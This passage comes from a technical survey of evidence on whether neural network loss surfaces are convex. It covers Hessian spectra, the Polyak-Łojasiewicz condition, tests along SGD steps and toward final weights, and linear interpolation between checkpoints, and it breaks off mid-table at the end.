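Text is never fully predictable, so a language model's loss stays well above zero. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (*A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, 2026) trained language models with 150 million weights, excluding embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted a floor of about 2.50 to the loss curves. At that loss, the typical probability of the right token is e^−2.5, or about 0.08, and the factor for the right token is about −0.92. So a small loss cannot be the reason the remainder is small.

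Cancellation can still make the remainder small. Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is "tea" 30% of the time and "coffee" 70% of the time, and the model predicts exactly these probabilities. The factor for "tea" is −0.7 in 30% of cases and +0.3 in the other 70%, which averages to zero. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context, the remainder would vanish on average, however high the loss. Real models match them only roughly, and the cancellation works only over a large sample of the same kind of text. On a small sample, much of the remainder is left as noise and can create negative eigenvalues that the full training loss doesn't have.

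### Curved valleys of minima

At a point of zero training loss the remainder is zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there. But the loss can be non-convex arbitrarily close to that point, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) proved in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* for overparameterised networks, which have more weights than output values to fit.

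An overparameterised network can usually fit its data exactly at a continuum of points. If the loss were convex, these minimisers would form a convex set, because the loss at the average of two minimisers couldn't exceed the minimum. But the outputs are nonlinear in the weights, so the set of exact fits is generally curved, and the average of two exact fits lies off it. The loss is then not convex in any neighbourhood of these minima. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that the theory of overparameterised models cannot rest on even local convexity.

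The smallest case is the two-weight network from the opening section. With its weights now called a and b, the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²,

with minimisers along the curved valley ab = 1. The gap between two nearby minimisers is slightly negative, as before, but a pair of points across the valley, equally far apart at about 0.28, has a much larger positive gap:

- The points (e^0.1, e^−0.1) and (e^−0.1, e^0.1) lie in the valley and have a gap of −0.0001.
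- The points (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) lie on opposite sides of the valley and have losses of 0.0441 and 0.0361. Their average, (1, 1), has zero loss, so the gap is +0.0401.

The positive gap is about 400 times the size of the negative one. This ratio grows at shorter distances, because the gap across the valley shrinks with the square of the distance and the gap along the valley shrinks with its fourth power. At half the distance, the ratio is about 1,600. So a training run that bounces from wall to wall would pass the Jensen test nearly every time, even though the surface is not convex near any of its minima.

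The Hessian shows where the downward bending is. In each curvature entry below, the Gauss-Newton part comes first and the remainder second:

| Point | ab − 1 | Curvature across the valley | Curvature along the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.21 | 4.84 + 0.42 = 5.26 | 0 − 0.42 = −0.42 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | −0.19 | 3.24 − 0.38 = 2.86 | 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 |

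In the direction along the valley, the Gauss-Newton part is zero, so the sign of the curvature depends on the remainder, which changes sign when ab − 1 does. Just beyond the valley, where ab is slightly above 1, the Hessian always has a negative eigenvalue. The proof by Liu et al. relies on the same change of sign. With n output values to fit, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most n directions of positive curvature, which leaves many directions where the remainder determines the sign of the curvature.

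The 150-million-weight language model is not overparameterised in this sense, since it has to predict 3 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues expect the loss to have isolated minima, and to be convex around each one, when a network has too few weights to fit its data exactly. But symmetries can create curved valleys in the loss surface of a network of any size. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, and varying that number traces a curve like ab = 1. The query and key weights of an ordinary attention head in a transformer can be rescaled in the same way.

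A penalty on large weights can remove the flat valley floor. Adding (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the two-weight loss leaves a single minimum among the positive weights, at a = b = √(1 − λ/2), where the curvature along the valley is 2λ. Milne's theorem generalises this by showing that the penalised loss is strongly convex between kinks wherever λ exceeds C√L.

However, the convex region can be extremely thin. With λ = 0.0005, the two-weight surface bends downward on the line a = b once ab exceeds 1.00025, and noise in SGD would easily carry the weights past that point. In a toy problem with two hidden units and λ = 0.4, Milne found that the bound held over 87% of the decrease in loss on average. For larger networks, the bound was hard to satisfy without reducing test performance.

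Milne then measured curvature along the gradient in standard image classifiers. It stayed positive over the last 80% of the loss decrease on MNIST and over nearly the whole decrease on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But Song and colleagues found that the gradient lies almost entirely within the few directions of highest curvature, so this test provides little evidence about negative eigenvalues.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

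Gradient descent can work well in a curved valley because it doesn't actually need convexity. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition is enough. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, called PL*, a non-negative loss must satisfy

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w)

for some μ > 0 throughout a region. Wherever the loss is high, the gradient is then large too, so the region contains no poor local minima, saddle points or plateaus. If no curvature in the region exceeds β and the learning rate η is at most 1/β, a gradient step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². Inserting the condition gives

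L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ημ/2) L(wₜ),

so the loss falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step. If the condition holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, with a radius on the order of 1/μ, the ball also contains an exact fit. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for SGD as well.

In the two-weight example, ‖∇L‖² = 4(a² + b²)L, so the condition holds with μ = 4 wherever a² + b² is at least 1. This region includes the entire valley, where convexity fails, and excludes only the area around the saddle point at the origin.

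For a general network with squared error, μ can be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the outputs. That eigenvalue is always zero if there are fewer weights than output values. Liu and colleagues prove that wide enough networks satisfy PL* around their random starting point. For very large models trained on very large datasets, they propose a weaker version that must hold only while the loss is above some threshold.

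PL* does not justify averaging weights. The two minimisers in the valley satisfy it perfectly, yet their average has a higher loss than either.

### How much negative curvature is too much

A surface is weakly convex if none of its Hessian eigenvalues is below −ε, so adding (ε/2)‖w‖² would make it convex. The integral formula then implies that two checkpoints a distance ‖Δ‖ apart have a gap of at least −ε‖Δ‖²/8. The widest pairs of Athiwaratkun and colleagues are 40 apart, which gives a lower bound of −200ε. An ε of 0.00005 would rule out gaps below −0.01 in the loss.

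The effect of negative curvature also depends on the length of training, because a displacement in a direction with curvature −ε grows by a factor of about e^(ηεT) over T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 epochs of 391 steps, the exponent stays below 1 only if ε is below about 0.00026.

*Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (Richards and Rabbat, 2021) uses a similar exponent to bound the difference between training loss and expected loss on new data. If ε is small enough given the learning rate and number of steps, and there are enough training examples, the bound has the same order as in the convex case. The theorem requires a limit on negative eigenvalues only at the points gradient descent visits, but the bound on the Jensen gap requires it along the whole line between checkpoints.

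They also show that, for two-layer networks with suitably scaled outputs, ε shrinks as the network gets wider. *Asymptotic convexity of wide and shallow neural networks* (Borkar and Pandit, 2025) proves that a simple model of such networks approaches convexity as width grows.

### How to estimate the eigenvalues

The Hessian of a model with 150 million weights has more than 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes only about as much computation as two gradients. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature starts from a random vector and repeats this multiplication m times. This produces m values, each representing a group of eigenvalues, and weights that estimate the fraction of all eigenvalues in each group. The method finds the most extreme eigenvalues first and those near zero last.

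Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten steps reach only about one hundredth of it. On the invented surface from earlier, with 100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million of −0.0005, it would take about 140 steps to separate the negative eigenvalues from zero. Ten steps would merge them into one peak at zero.

Some measures deliberately leave out such directions. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) studies networks that store a single image in their weights, and defines negative spectral mass as the share of eigenvalues below −0.001 times the largest one. Because the cutoff is relative, multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the measure. The cutoff also excludes the large cluster of eigenvalues near zero, whose signs the estimate cannot reliably determine. On the invented surface,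 the cutoff is −0.01, so the negative spectral mass is zero.

A spectrum also describes the surface only at the checkpoint, where curvature hardly affects the gap, so the two measurements can disagree even when both are correct.

### Image classifiers

Levent Sagun and colleagues directly computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks in 2016 and 2017. Vardan Papyan (2018) and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) then applied Lanczos quadrature to larger image classifiers. Their spectra had the pattern described earlier, with roughly one large positive outlier per class. Around the same time, Yao and colleagues released PyHessian, a software package that made such measurements much easier.

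According to Bu and colleagues' summary of work by Papyan, the PyHessian group and others, the Hessian often has many large negative eigenvalues at the random starting point. These move quickly towards zero during training and become much smaller in magnitude than the positive ones. Richards and Rabbat cite earlier experiments with the same trend, which we would expect from the shrinking remainder. But because the trend is only in the eigenvalues' size, the Hessian could still have a very large number of slightly negative ones.

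### Language models

The curvature looks very different in the largest models. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, using a quarter of a collection of Wikipedia articles. The estimated eigenvalues ranged from −82,222 to +21,408, so the most negative one was almost four times the size of the largest positive one. On 1% of a news dataset, the range was −72,160 to +23,686. The Lanczos weights in the Wikipedia estimate correspond to about 22 large negative eigenvalues and 28 large positive ones, out of 70 billion.

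These counts are very rough because they come from a single random starting vector. Rounding errors can produce "ghosts", repeated copies of the same eigenvalue, unless the program keeps all the vectors perpendicular, which takes too much memory at this scale. The two most negative values, −82,222 and −81,375, might therefore be one eigenvalue. By the 1/m² rule, the peak near zero could hide eigenvalues smaller than about 800 in absolute value.

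The choice of text is a bigger problem. These spectra describe the loss on Wikipedia and news articles, not the loss that DeepSeek minimised. Granziol could compare the two kinds of loss for Pythia, a 12-billion-weight model, because its training data, the Pile, is public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared from the estimate as the sample of the Pile grew, but on Wikipedia they stayed large even with more data. (The Pile contains a copy of English Wikipedia, so the difference may come from the mix of text rather than from Wikipedia being new to the model.) *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that reducing the sample from 1% of the training data to 0.1% and then 0.01% increased both the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative ones. Both results fit the cancellation argument, in which the remainder averages out only over a large sample of the text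 the model has learned to predict.

For the same reason, a measurement on a still larger model is weak evidence about training. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found "extremely large negative eigenvalues" in the Hessian of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They ran ten Lanczos steps on 64-token stretches of Wikipedia text, and they call their plot of the eigenvalues only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained on.

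Their method replaces the exact Hessian-vector product with the difference between gradients at two nearby points. This averages the curvature between the points and can smooth away narrow ripples. If the points are too close together, rounding error dominates the result. In tests on a 160-million-weight Pythia model, clear outlier eigenvalues appeared only when the step between the points was between 0.0001 and 0.001. Steps ten times smaller or larger than this range gave a spectrum like that of a random matrix. Random symmetric matrices typically have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a badly chosen step can falsely indicate negative curvature.

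The most careful measurement used a much smaller model. Meterez and colleagues took 1,200 Lanczos steps at each checkpoint, averaged over 10 million tokens, and kept all the vectors perpendicular, which required about 750 gigabytes of memory per checkpoint. Averaging over 100 million tokens instead made no significant difference. They examined models trained with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences at 10%, 50% and 100% of training. Negative eigenvalues were still present, and the spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end. So the decline seen in image classifiers does not continue until the negative eigenvalues are gone.

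Meterez and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, so they also computed the Hessian in coordinates rescaled by those step sizes. In these coordinates the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. Nearly all of them came from the first layer of the feed-forward blocks. The group suspects that the cause is units in that layer that are almost never active. Such units have tiny gradients, which Adam turns into very large step sizes. Rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative, so these outliers do not make the surface any less convex than it was in the original coordinates. However, they make the downward curvature much stronger for Adam than the raw Hessian suggests.

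The group also tested how much the remainder affects training. At a checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic that kept the current gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix but dropped the remainder, which made the quadratic exactly convex. They trained on this substitute and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss. At batch size 64, starting from the halfway checkpoint, the substitute failed to predict the decrease in loss to within 10% for any measurable stretch. Starting at 90% of training, it succeeded for another 8.4% of the training budget. A convex model can therefore predict progress late in training well even though the true Hessian still has negative eigenvalues.

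The learning rate in these runs decayed towards the end. The approximation tracked training very poorly when the learning rate was constant and the weights were averaged, which is closer to how SWA collects its checkpoints.

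## Convexity from one step to the next and towards the final weights

Other tests of convexity compare each point of the SGD path with the next one, or with the weights at the end of a run. The two comparisons can disagree. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) found that GPT-2's loss looked convex from step to step, but the downhill direction pointed, on balance, away from the final weights.

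### The loss along a single step

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) measured the loss at ten evenly spaced points on the line from each point of the path to the next. They used SGD without momentum. They computed each step from a mini-batch but measured the loss on the full training set, so their curves show the surface being tested for convexity. In the main runs, they trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 100 and a fixed learning rate of 0.1.

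For most of training, the curves were roughly convex, with a minimum between the two ends. Xing and colleagues concluded that SGD jumps between the walls of a valley, some way above the floor, rather than sliding along the floor. Gradient descent on the full data did this even more regularly. After about 20 steps, its successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. SGD's successive gradients were less opposed, and after 40 steps SGD was about 1.7 from its starting point, compared with about 1.4 for gradient descent.

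They also counted the steps that crossed a barrier, meaning that some point on the line had a higher loss than both ends. Each count below covers one epoch of 450 steps:

| Network and data | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0 | 3 | 5 | (ended at epoch 40) |

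A loss surface with any barrier is not exactly convex. At epoch 100, SGD crossed a barrier on 2.9% of steps for VGG-11 and 5.1% for ResNet-56. By this measure, the surface becomes less convex late in training, whereas others have described it as most convex then. But for VGG-11, the network whose barrier heights Xing and colleagues examined, the barriers were much lower than the training loss at the time, so the violations of convexity were small.

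Counting barriers also misses many violations of convexity. If the loss along a step is 1 − t², it falls from 1 to 0 without a barrier, but it curves downward throughout and its Jensen gap is −¼.

Xing and colleagues also inferred that the valley floor has barriers, because the lowest loss on successive lines rose and fell under SGD. This evidence is weaker, because noise that moves the weights sideways can make the floor appear to rise where there is no barrier. On the convex bowl x² + y², for example, the lowest loss along a line in the x direction is 0 if y = 0 and 1 if y = 1.

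### Why a step tends to cross the steepest direction

On a quadratic loss, a gradient step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If ηλ is below 1, the weights stay on the same side of the minimum. If it is between 1 and 2, they cross to the other side but land closer to the minimum. If it is above 2, they land farther away with each step, and training diverges in that direction.

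Training often runs close to this limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, by Cai, Huang and colleagues, cites a 2021 observation by Cohen and colleagues that in gradient descent on the full data, the largest Hessian eigenvalue concentrates near 2/η. This is called the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue would be about 20. The factor 1 − ηλ is then −1, so each step lands at the same height on the opposite wall, with the minimum halfway between. Xing's test would show a convex curve on such a step, whatever the surface's shape in flatter directions.

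Tran and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour with SGD with momentum and with AdamW, a variant of Adam. In place of the largest eigenvalue, they measured how much the gradient changed per unit of distance moved, which takes less compute. This ratio rose when the learning rate fell, as the limit 2/η does.

They also took the gradient at the new point on a fresh mini-batch and multiplied it by the step. A positive product means the loss is rising in the direction of the step, so the step has overshot. The average product was positive in almost all their deep-learning runs. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, where the average became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to C4, another text dataset.

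Overshooting by itself implies upward curvature. Let g(t) be the loss along the step, with t running from 0 to 1. Then

∫₀¹ g''(t) dt = g'(1) − g'(0).

If the step starts downhill and ends uphill, g'(0) is negative and g'(1) is positive, so the average curvature along the step is positive. Testing single steps therefore tends to sample lines along which the surface bends upward.

The size of this bias is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. The gradient's component in a principal direction is the curvature λᵢ times the displacement xᵢ, so the curvature along the gradient is

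Σ λᵢ³xᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²xᵢ².

Compared with a random line, the gradient gives each direction extra weight in proportion to the square of its curvature. If the displacement is equally large in every direction on the invented surface with 100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million of −0.0005, the downward-bending directions reduce the curvature along the gradient only from 10 to 9.99975, whereas they cancelled half of the upward curvature in the mean Jensen gap. Comparing neighbouring points is therefore an even more lenient test of convexity than comparing separated checkpoints.

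Cai and colleagues find that negative curvature persists throughout training in language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They call this the "Edge of Convexity" and identify it as a reason quadratic approximations fail at any learning rate.

### The loss on one mini-batch

Sandler and colleagues, who used a quadratic model of SGD to relate averaging to a lower learning rate, also found that the loss on fixed mini-batches was remarkably convex-like along the path. For ResNets, a quadratic function described this loss accurately, and a single gradient step with a large enough learning rate brought the loss on a mini-batch close to its minimum.

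An average of convex functions is convex, so if every mini-batch loss were convex throughout the same region, the full training loss would be convex there too. Convexity along a single large step does not show that a mini-batch loss is convex throughout a region, because the step follows that mini-batch's own gradient, which again favours directions of upward curvature.

Mini-batch losses should also look convex for a simpler reason. A network with a million weights can fit 128 pictures with only a small change to its weights. Over such a small change, its outputs vary almost linearly with the weights, which makes the loss nearly convex. Fitting all 50,000 pictures at once takes a much larger change, over which the outputs may not stay close to linear.

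### Convexity relative to a single point

The convergence proof for SGD never compares two arbitrary points of the path. Until its last step it compares each point w only with the minimiser m. Researchers have therefore studied conditions that involve only such pairs. Each condition in the table must hold for every w in the region other than m, and the minimiser in every example is the origin:

| Condition | Inequality | A non-convex function that satisfies it |
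|---|---|---|
| One-point convexity | ∇L(w)·(w − m) > 0 | x²/(1 + x²) |
| Star-convexity | ∇L(w)·(w − m) ≥ L(w) − L(m) | a²b² |
| Restricted secant inequality | ∇L(w)·(w − m) ≥ μ‖w − m‖² for some μ > 0 | x² + 3sin²x |

One-point convexity requires only that the downhill direction make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction to m. For example, the function x²/(1 + x²) always slopes down towards x = 0, but it is convex only within about 0.58 of that point.

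Star-convexity requires the convexity inequality to hold only for chords that end at a fixed point m. For example, the function a²b² is star-convex about the origin, because at distance t along any line from the origin it equals a nonnegative constant times t⁴, which is convex. The function as a whole is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 1/16 at their average, (½, ½), which makes the Jensen gap negative.

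The restricted secant inequality requires the slope towards m to be at least μ times the distance from m. The function x² + 3sin²x satisfies it with μ = 0.69, even though its second derivative falls as low as −4. The average of the function's values at 0 and π is 4.93, but its value at the midpoint is 5.47. So the Jensen gap can be negative when the inequality holds, even for a pair of points that includes the minimiser.

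The first part of the convergence proof uses only star-convexity to bound the mean excess loss along the path. The proof then uses Jensen's inequality to go from that mean to the loss of the averaged weights, which star-convexity does not justify. The restricted secant inequality instead guarantees that each step multiplies the expected squared distance to m by at most 1 − 2ημ and adds at most η²G² for the noise, where G² bounds the mean squared gradient length. The weights approach m, but the loss at the average of two checkpoints can still exceed the mean of their losses.

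### Gradients that point to the end of the run

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, use these ideas to explain how SGD gets past poor local minima. They treat SGD as gradient descent on a loss blurred by the gradient noise, the view that Nitanda and colleagues later applied to averaging. Their theorem assumes that the blurred loss satisfies the restricted secant inequality, which they call one-point strong convexity, towards some point m with constant c. For a suitable learning rate η, SGD then gets close to m and stays there for a given number of steps with probability at least one half. Its squared distance from m settles at order ηr²/c, up to a logarithmic factor, where r is an upper bound on the length of the noise. Lowering the learning rate can bring the weights closer to m.

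To see whether real networks resemble this, they trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, each with roughly a million weights, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each combination five times for 300 epochs. At the start of every epoch t, they computed the inner product of the downhill direction, −∇L(wₜ), and the direction to the final weights, w₃₀₀ − wₜ. It was positive in all five runs of each combination from the fifth epoch onwards, except during an initial period for DenseNet on CIFAR-10.

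At each epoch, they also drew 100 random points within 0.5 of the path, their upper limit on the length of an SGD step, and all the inner products were positive. Points one SGD step away gave similar results. But a VGG network with about a million weights did not show the pattern, so it does not hold for all image classifiers.

In 2019, Yi Zhou and colleagues proved that SGD converges to a global minimum if the training loss can reach zero and the path is star-convex towards that minimum. Their experiments on image classifiers supported the star-convexity assumption.

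### When the run chooses its own end point

The trouble with using the final weights as m is that the gradients themselves carried the run there. With a constant learning rate, the expansion of squared distances used in the convergence proof gives, for any path of T steps,

η Σ gₜ·(wₜ − w_T) = ½‖w₀ − w_T‖² + ½ Σ ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖²,

where gₜ is the mini-batch gradient that produced step t. The right side is positive for every path that moves at all. Even if the surface were flat and every gₜ pure noise, the mini-batch gradients would seem, on average, to aim at the final weights.

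In high dimensions, a step of such a random walk has a cosine of about 1/√n with the direction to the walk's endpoint when n steps remain. With 10,000 steps left, this is 0.01. For real mini-batch gradients, the corresponding cosines are often between 0.01 and 0.1, on tasks that include image classification, language modelling on WikiText-2 and the segmentation of aerial photographs. These cosines need to be compared with the random-walk value before they can be used as evidence about the surface.

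Kleinberg and colleagues used the gradient of the loss itself, which is zero on a flat surface, so the identity does not guarantee their result. But if a run drifts down a long slope, its earlier gradients will point roughly towards its end, because the end is farther down the slope.

They raised this "chicken-and-egg concern" themselves and answered it with another experiment. They trained a small ResNet and a small DenseNet, each with about 10,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs. From there they ran SGD 50 times with different random seeds for 140 more epochs. The 50 end points were at least 40 apart. They took the inner products of the gradients from each run with the directions to the end points of the other runs. Of the 343,000 inner products for the ResNet, only two were not positive. For the DenseNet, 0.1% were not positive.

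This is much better evidence than a comparison with a run's own final weights. But the 50 runs shared their first 10 epochs, and the learning rate stayed at 0.1, so the weights may not have settled near any minimum. A shared slope would explain the result as well as a shared bowl would, because on a tilted plane every gradient points the same way and any point far enough downhill passes the test. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the surface as locally a "slope".

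No surface can be one-point convex towards two end points everywhere. On the line between end points A and B, the directions to A and to B are opposite, so the downhill direction cannot make an angle of less than 90 degrees with both. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that SGD almost never visits such places. However, the average of two end points is such a place, so good behaviour along the SGD paths does not show that the average is good.

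Kleinberg and colleagues also branched off from a run at different epochs and trained each branch for 150 epochs at a lower learning rate. Later branches ended farther from the run's starting weights and had lower training loss. They interpret the endpoints as different local minima, each with its own one-point convex path. If they are right, the loss is not convex over any region containing these minima, because all local minima of a convex function have the same value. But the early branches could also have been moving slowly down the same long valley as the later ones when training stopped.

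### The convexity gap and the convexity ratio

Tran and colleagues measured convexity both from step to step and towards final weights, in the same set of experiments. For the current weights x, reference weights y and the loss f on one mini-batch, they defined the convexity gap as

f(x) − f(y) − ∇f(x)·(x − y).

The convexity gap is the height at y of the tangent plane to the loss at x, minus the loss at y. It is never positive for a convex function, so a positive value means non-convexity. The Jensen gap has the opposite sign convention. For a quadratic loss, the convexity gap is exactly −4 times the Jensen gap of the same two points.

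For other smooth losses, the two gaps give weight to different parts of the line. Let h(s) be the loss on the line from x at s = 0 to y at s = 1. The convexity gap is then

−∫₀¹ (1 − s) h''(s) ds,

so curvature at the current weights counts most, and not curvature at the midpoint as in the Jensen gap.

In the step-to-step comparison, y is the previous point on the path. Tran and colleagues averaged the gaps over many steps, because convergence proofs also add up inequalities over the whole run and could still hold if the inequality occasionally failed. They first checked the method on problems known to be convex, including logistic regression, where no gap was positive.

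The convexity ratio covers longer distances. It divides one sum over the path by another:

Σ ∇F(xₜ)·(xₜ − x\*) / Σ (F(xₜ) − F(x\*)).

Here F is the loss on the full training set or on a very large batch, and x\* is the output of a previous training run. A convex loss gives a ratio of at least 1, and a quadratic bowl with its minimum at x\* gives exactly 2. This is closer to a test of star-convexity than of full convexity, since it involves only pairs that include x\*.

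If the ratio K is between 0 and 1, the standard bound on the mean excess loss still holds once it is multiplied by 1/K. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a ratio of 0.1 after a million steps gives the same guarantee as exact convexity after 10,000. If K is negative, the argument fails.

The experiments used ResNet-18 for images and two language models, BERT with 110 million weights and GPT-2 with 124 million. Tran and colleagues trained each model with SGD with momentum and with AdamW:

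| Model and data | Average convexity gap from step to step | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Negative, as for a convex loss | Convex behaviour with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Positive, so non-convex | Lack of convexity similar to GPT-2 |
| BERT, C4 | Frequently changes sign | Between 0.1 and 1 with both |
| GPT-2, the Pile | Negative, as for a convex loss | Negative with both |

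The CIFAR-10 result agrees with Xing's curves, but the ImageNet result is more informative. SGD steps tend to cross directions of upward curvature, so a negative convexity gap is only weak evidence for convexity, while a positive one is strong evidence against it. Both image runs used the same network design, so convexity on CIFAR-10 does not imply convexity on harder data.

The ratio depends little on the end of training, because each point is weighted by its excess loss and early points dominate the sums. If the first tenth of the measurements had a mean excess loss of 2 and the rest had a mean of 0.1, the first tenth would supply 69% of the total weight.

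*A Convexity-dependent Two-Phase Training Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that training moves from a non-convex region into a convex one, and that the relation between gradient length and loss can signal the change. Gradient length is relevant because, with very small steps on the full loss, the gradient gets shorter exactly when the curvature along it is positive. But in the runs by Tran and colleagues, gradient length hardly decreased for GPT-2 and increased on ImageNet, although the loss kept improving.

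A smooth loss is not always convex near a local minimum. The proposal also relies on the claim that it is, on the grounds that the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues there, but in curved valleys such as ab = 1, one eigenvalue is zero along the floor. *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks* also reports no obvious transition in simple measures of convexity when a run enters the region where it will converge.

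### How GPT-2 can look convex and non-convex at once

For GPT-2, convexity along single steps does not extend to the line from the path to the final weights. The two results are compatible because they concern different directions. For example, a valley could have steep sides and a floor that rises to a ridge before dropping to x\*. A run on the near side of the ridge bounces from wall to wall, and the loss curves upward along each step, so the convexity gap is negative. But the floor slopes down away from x\* there, so the ratio is also negative.

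A negative ratio does not necessarily mean that a ridge separates a run from its own final weights, because x\* came from another run. If that run had different random starting weights, x\* could lie near a copy of the network with its neurons in a different order. In a space with 124 million dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so ∇F(x)·x\* would be close to zero and the numerator would be mostly ∇F(x)·x, which is negative whenever going downhill makes the weights larger. Measuring the ratio towards the end points of several runs with a shared beginning, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with their inner products, would help distinguish these explanations.

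A negative ratio means that the usual proof cannot explain why training GPT-2 succeeded in these experiments. It does not rule out every use of convex theory for language models, since Bu and colleagues could fit bounds from that theory to loss curves.

The negative GPT-2 ratio comes from the 2024 version of the paper. The October 2025 revision by Tran and colleagues, *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*, describes the ratio as "typically positive". The GPT-2 result is therefore better treated as a warning that the two tests can disagree than as an established property of language models.

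## Straight lines and convex hulls between distant checkpoints

The initial and final weights of a run, or the final weights of two runs, lie much farther apart than neighbouring points on the SGD path. Researchers have measured the loss along straight lines between such distant points since 2014, and more recently throughout the convex hulls of many such points. Papers still routinely cite the 2014 measurement as evidence of near-convexity, although it is weak evidence.

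### From the initial weights to the final ones

Goodfellow and colleagues trained seven kinds of model, including classifiers for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent language model. For each one they computed the loss at the points

(1 − α)w₀ + αw_T

as α went from 0 to 1, where w₀ are the initial weights and w_T the final ones. The loss fell along the line with few obstacles. They called its shape "approximately convex" and concluded that anyone who knew the right direction could train the network with one coarse search along a line.

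Their own plots contain exceptions. The curves flatten near the initial weights, which a convex curve descending to a minimum cannot do. The CIFAR-10 network had a wide, low barrier near its starting point. A generative model of digits had a second local minimum with a high loss, but SGD passed it at a distance.

A loss can also fall steadily along a line without being convex. Their simplest model, with output w₁w₂x and a target of 1 at x = 1, has the two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² from the opening section. On the line from the origin to (1, 1), both weights equal t and the loss is (t² − 1)². It falls steadily from 1 to 0, but its second derivative, 12t² − 4, is negative over the first 58% of the line. The loss at the midpoint is 0.5625 and the mean of the two ends is 0.5, so the Jensen gap is −0.0625.

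In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) proved that the loss keeps falling along the line under a condition that doesn't require convexity either. As the weights move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve, which they assume ends at the targets. If the direction of this curve turns by less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error falls the whole way. In the two-weight model, the output t² moves straight from 0 to 1, so the condition holds. The loss still bends downward for more than half the line, because the output changes slowly at first and then speeds up.

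SGD does not follow this line, so the 2014 result is poor evidence about the region where training ends up. The fall in loss along the line also doesn't depend on where the run began. Lucas and colleagues drew lines to the same final weights from unrelated random starting points, for a digit classifier and a ResNet-20, and the loss fell in the same way. The fall seems to reflect the large difference between trained and untrained weights more than the shape of the surface along any particular run.

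### Where the steady fall fails

In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment on larger networks with 100 points per line. He used the test loss because computing the training loss on ImageNet at so many points would have taken too much computation. The digit classifier behaved as before. But for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value until close to the final weights. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, he detected no drop before the last point.

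A plateau of this kind is far from convex. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's loss is 2.3 at the start of the line, which corresponds to random guessing, still 2.3 halfway along, and 0.3 at the end. The Jensen gap between the two ends is then 1.3 − 2.3 = −1.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) gives a possible cause of plateaus on the line from the initial to the final weights. In a ten-layer ReLU network whose initial weights are close to zero, every weight has about half its final value at the midpoint. Each layer halves the image's signal relative to the trained network, so the signal reaches the output with only about a thousandth of its final strength, while the last layer's biases still have half of theirs. The output then hardly depends on the image. For a simplified model, the paper proves that the loss stays on a plateau while the biases dominate and later falls steadily.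 Such a plateau is not necessarily an obstacle to SGD.

In other settings the loss rises somewhere on the line. Lucas and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection with pictures of clothing. Among those that reached a training loss below 0.1, the following shares did not have a steady fall:

| Learning rate | SGD | SGD with batch normalization | Adam | Adam with batch normalization |
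|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
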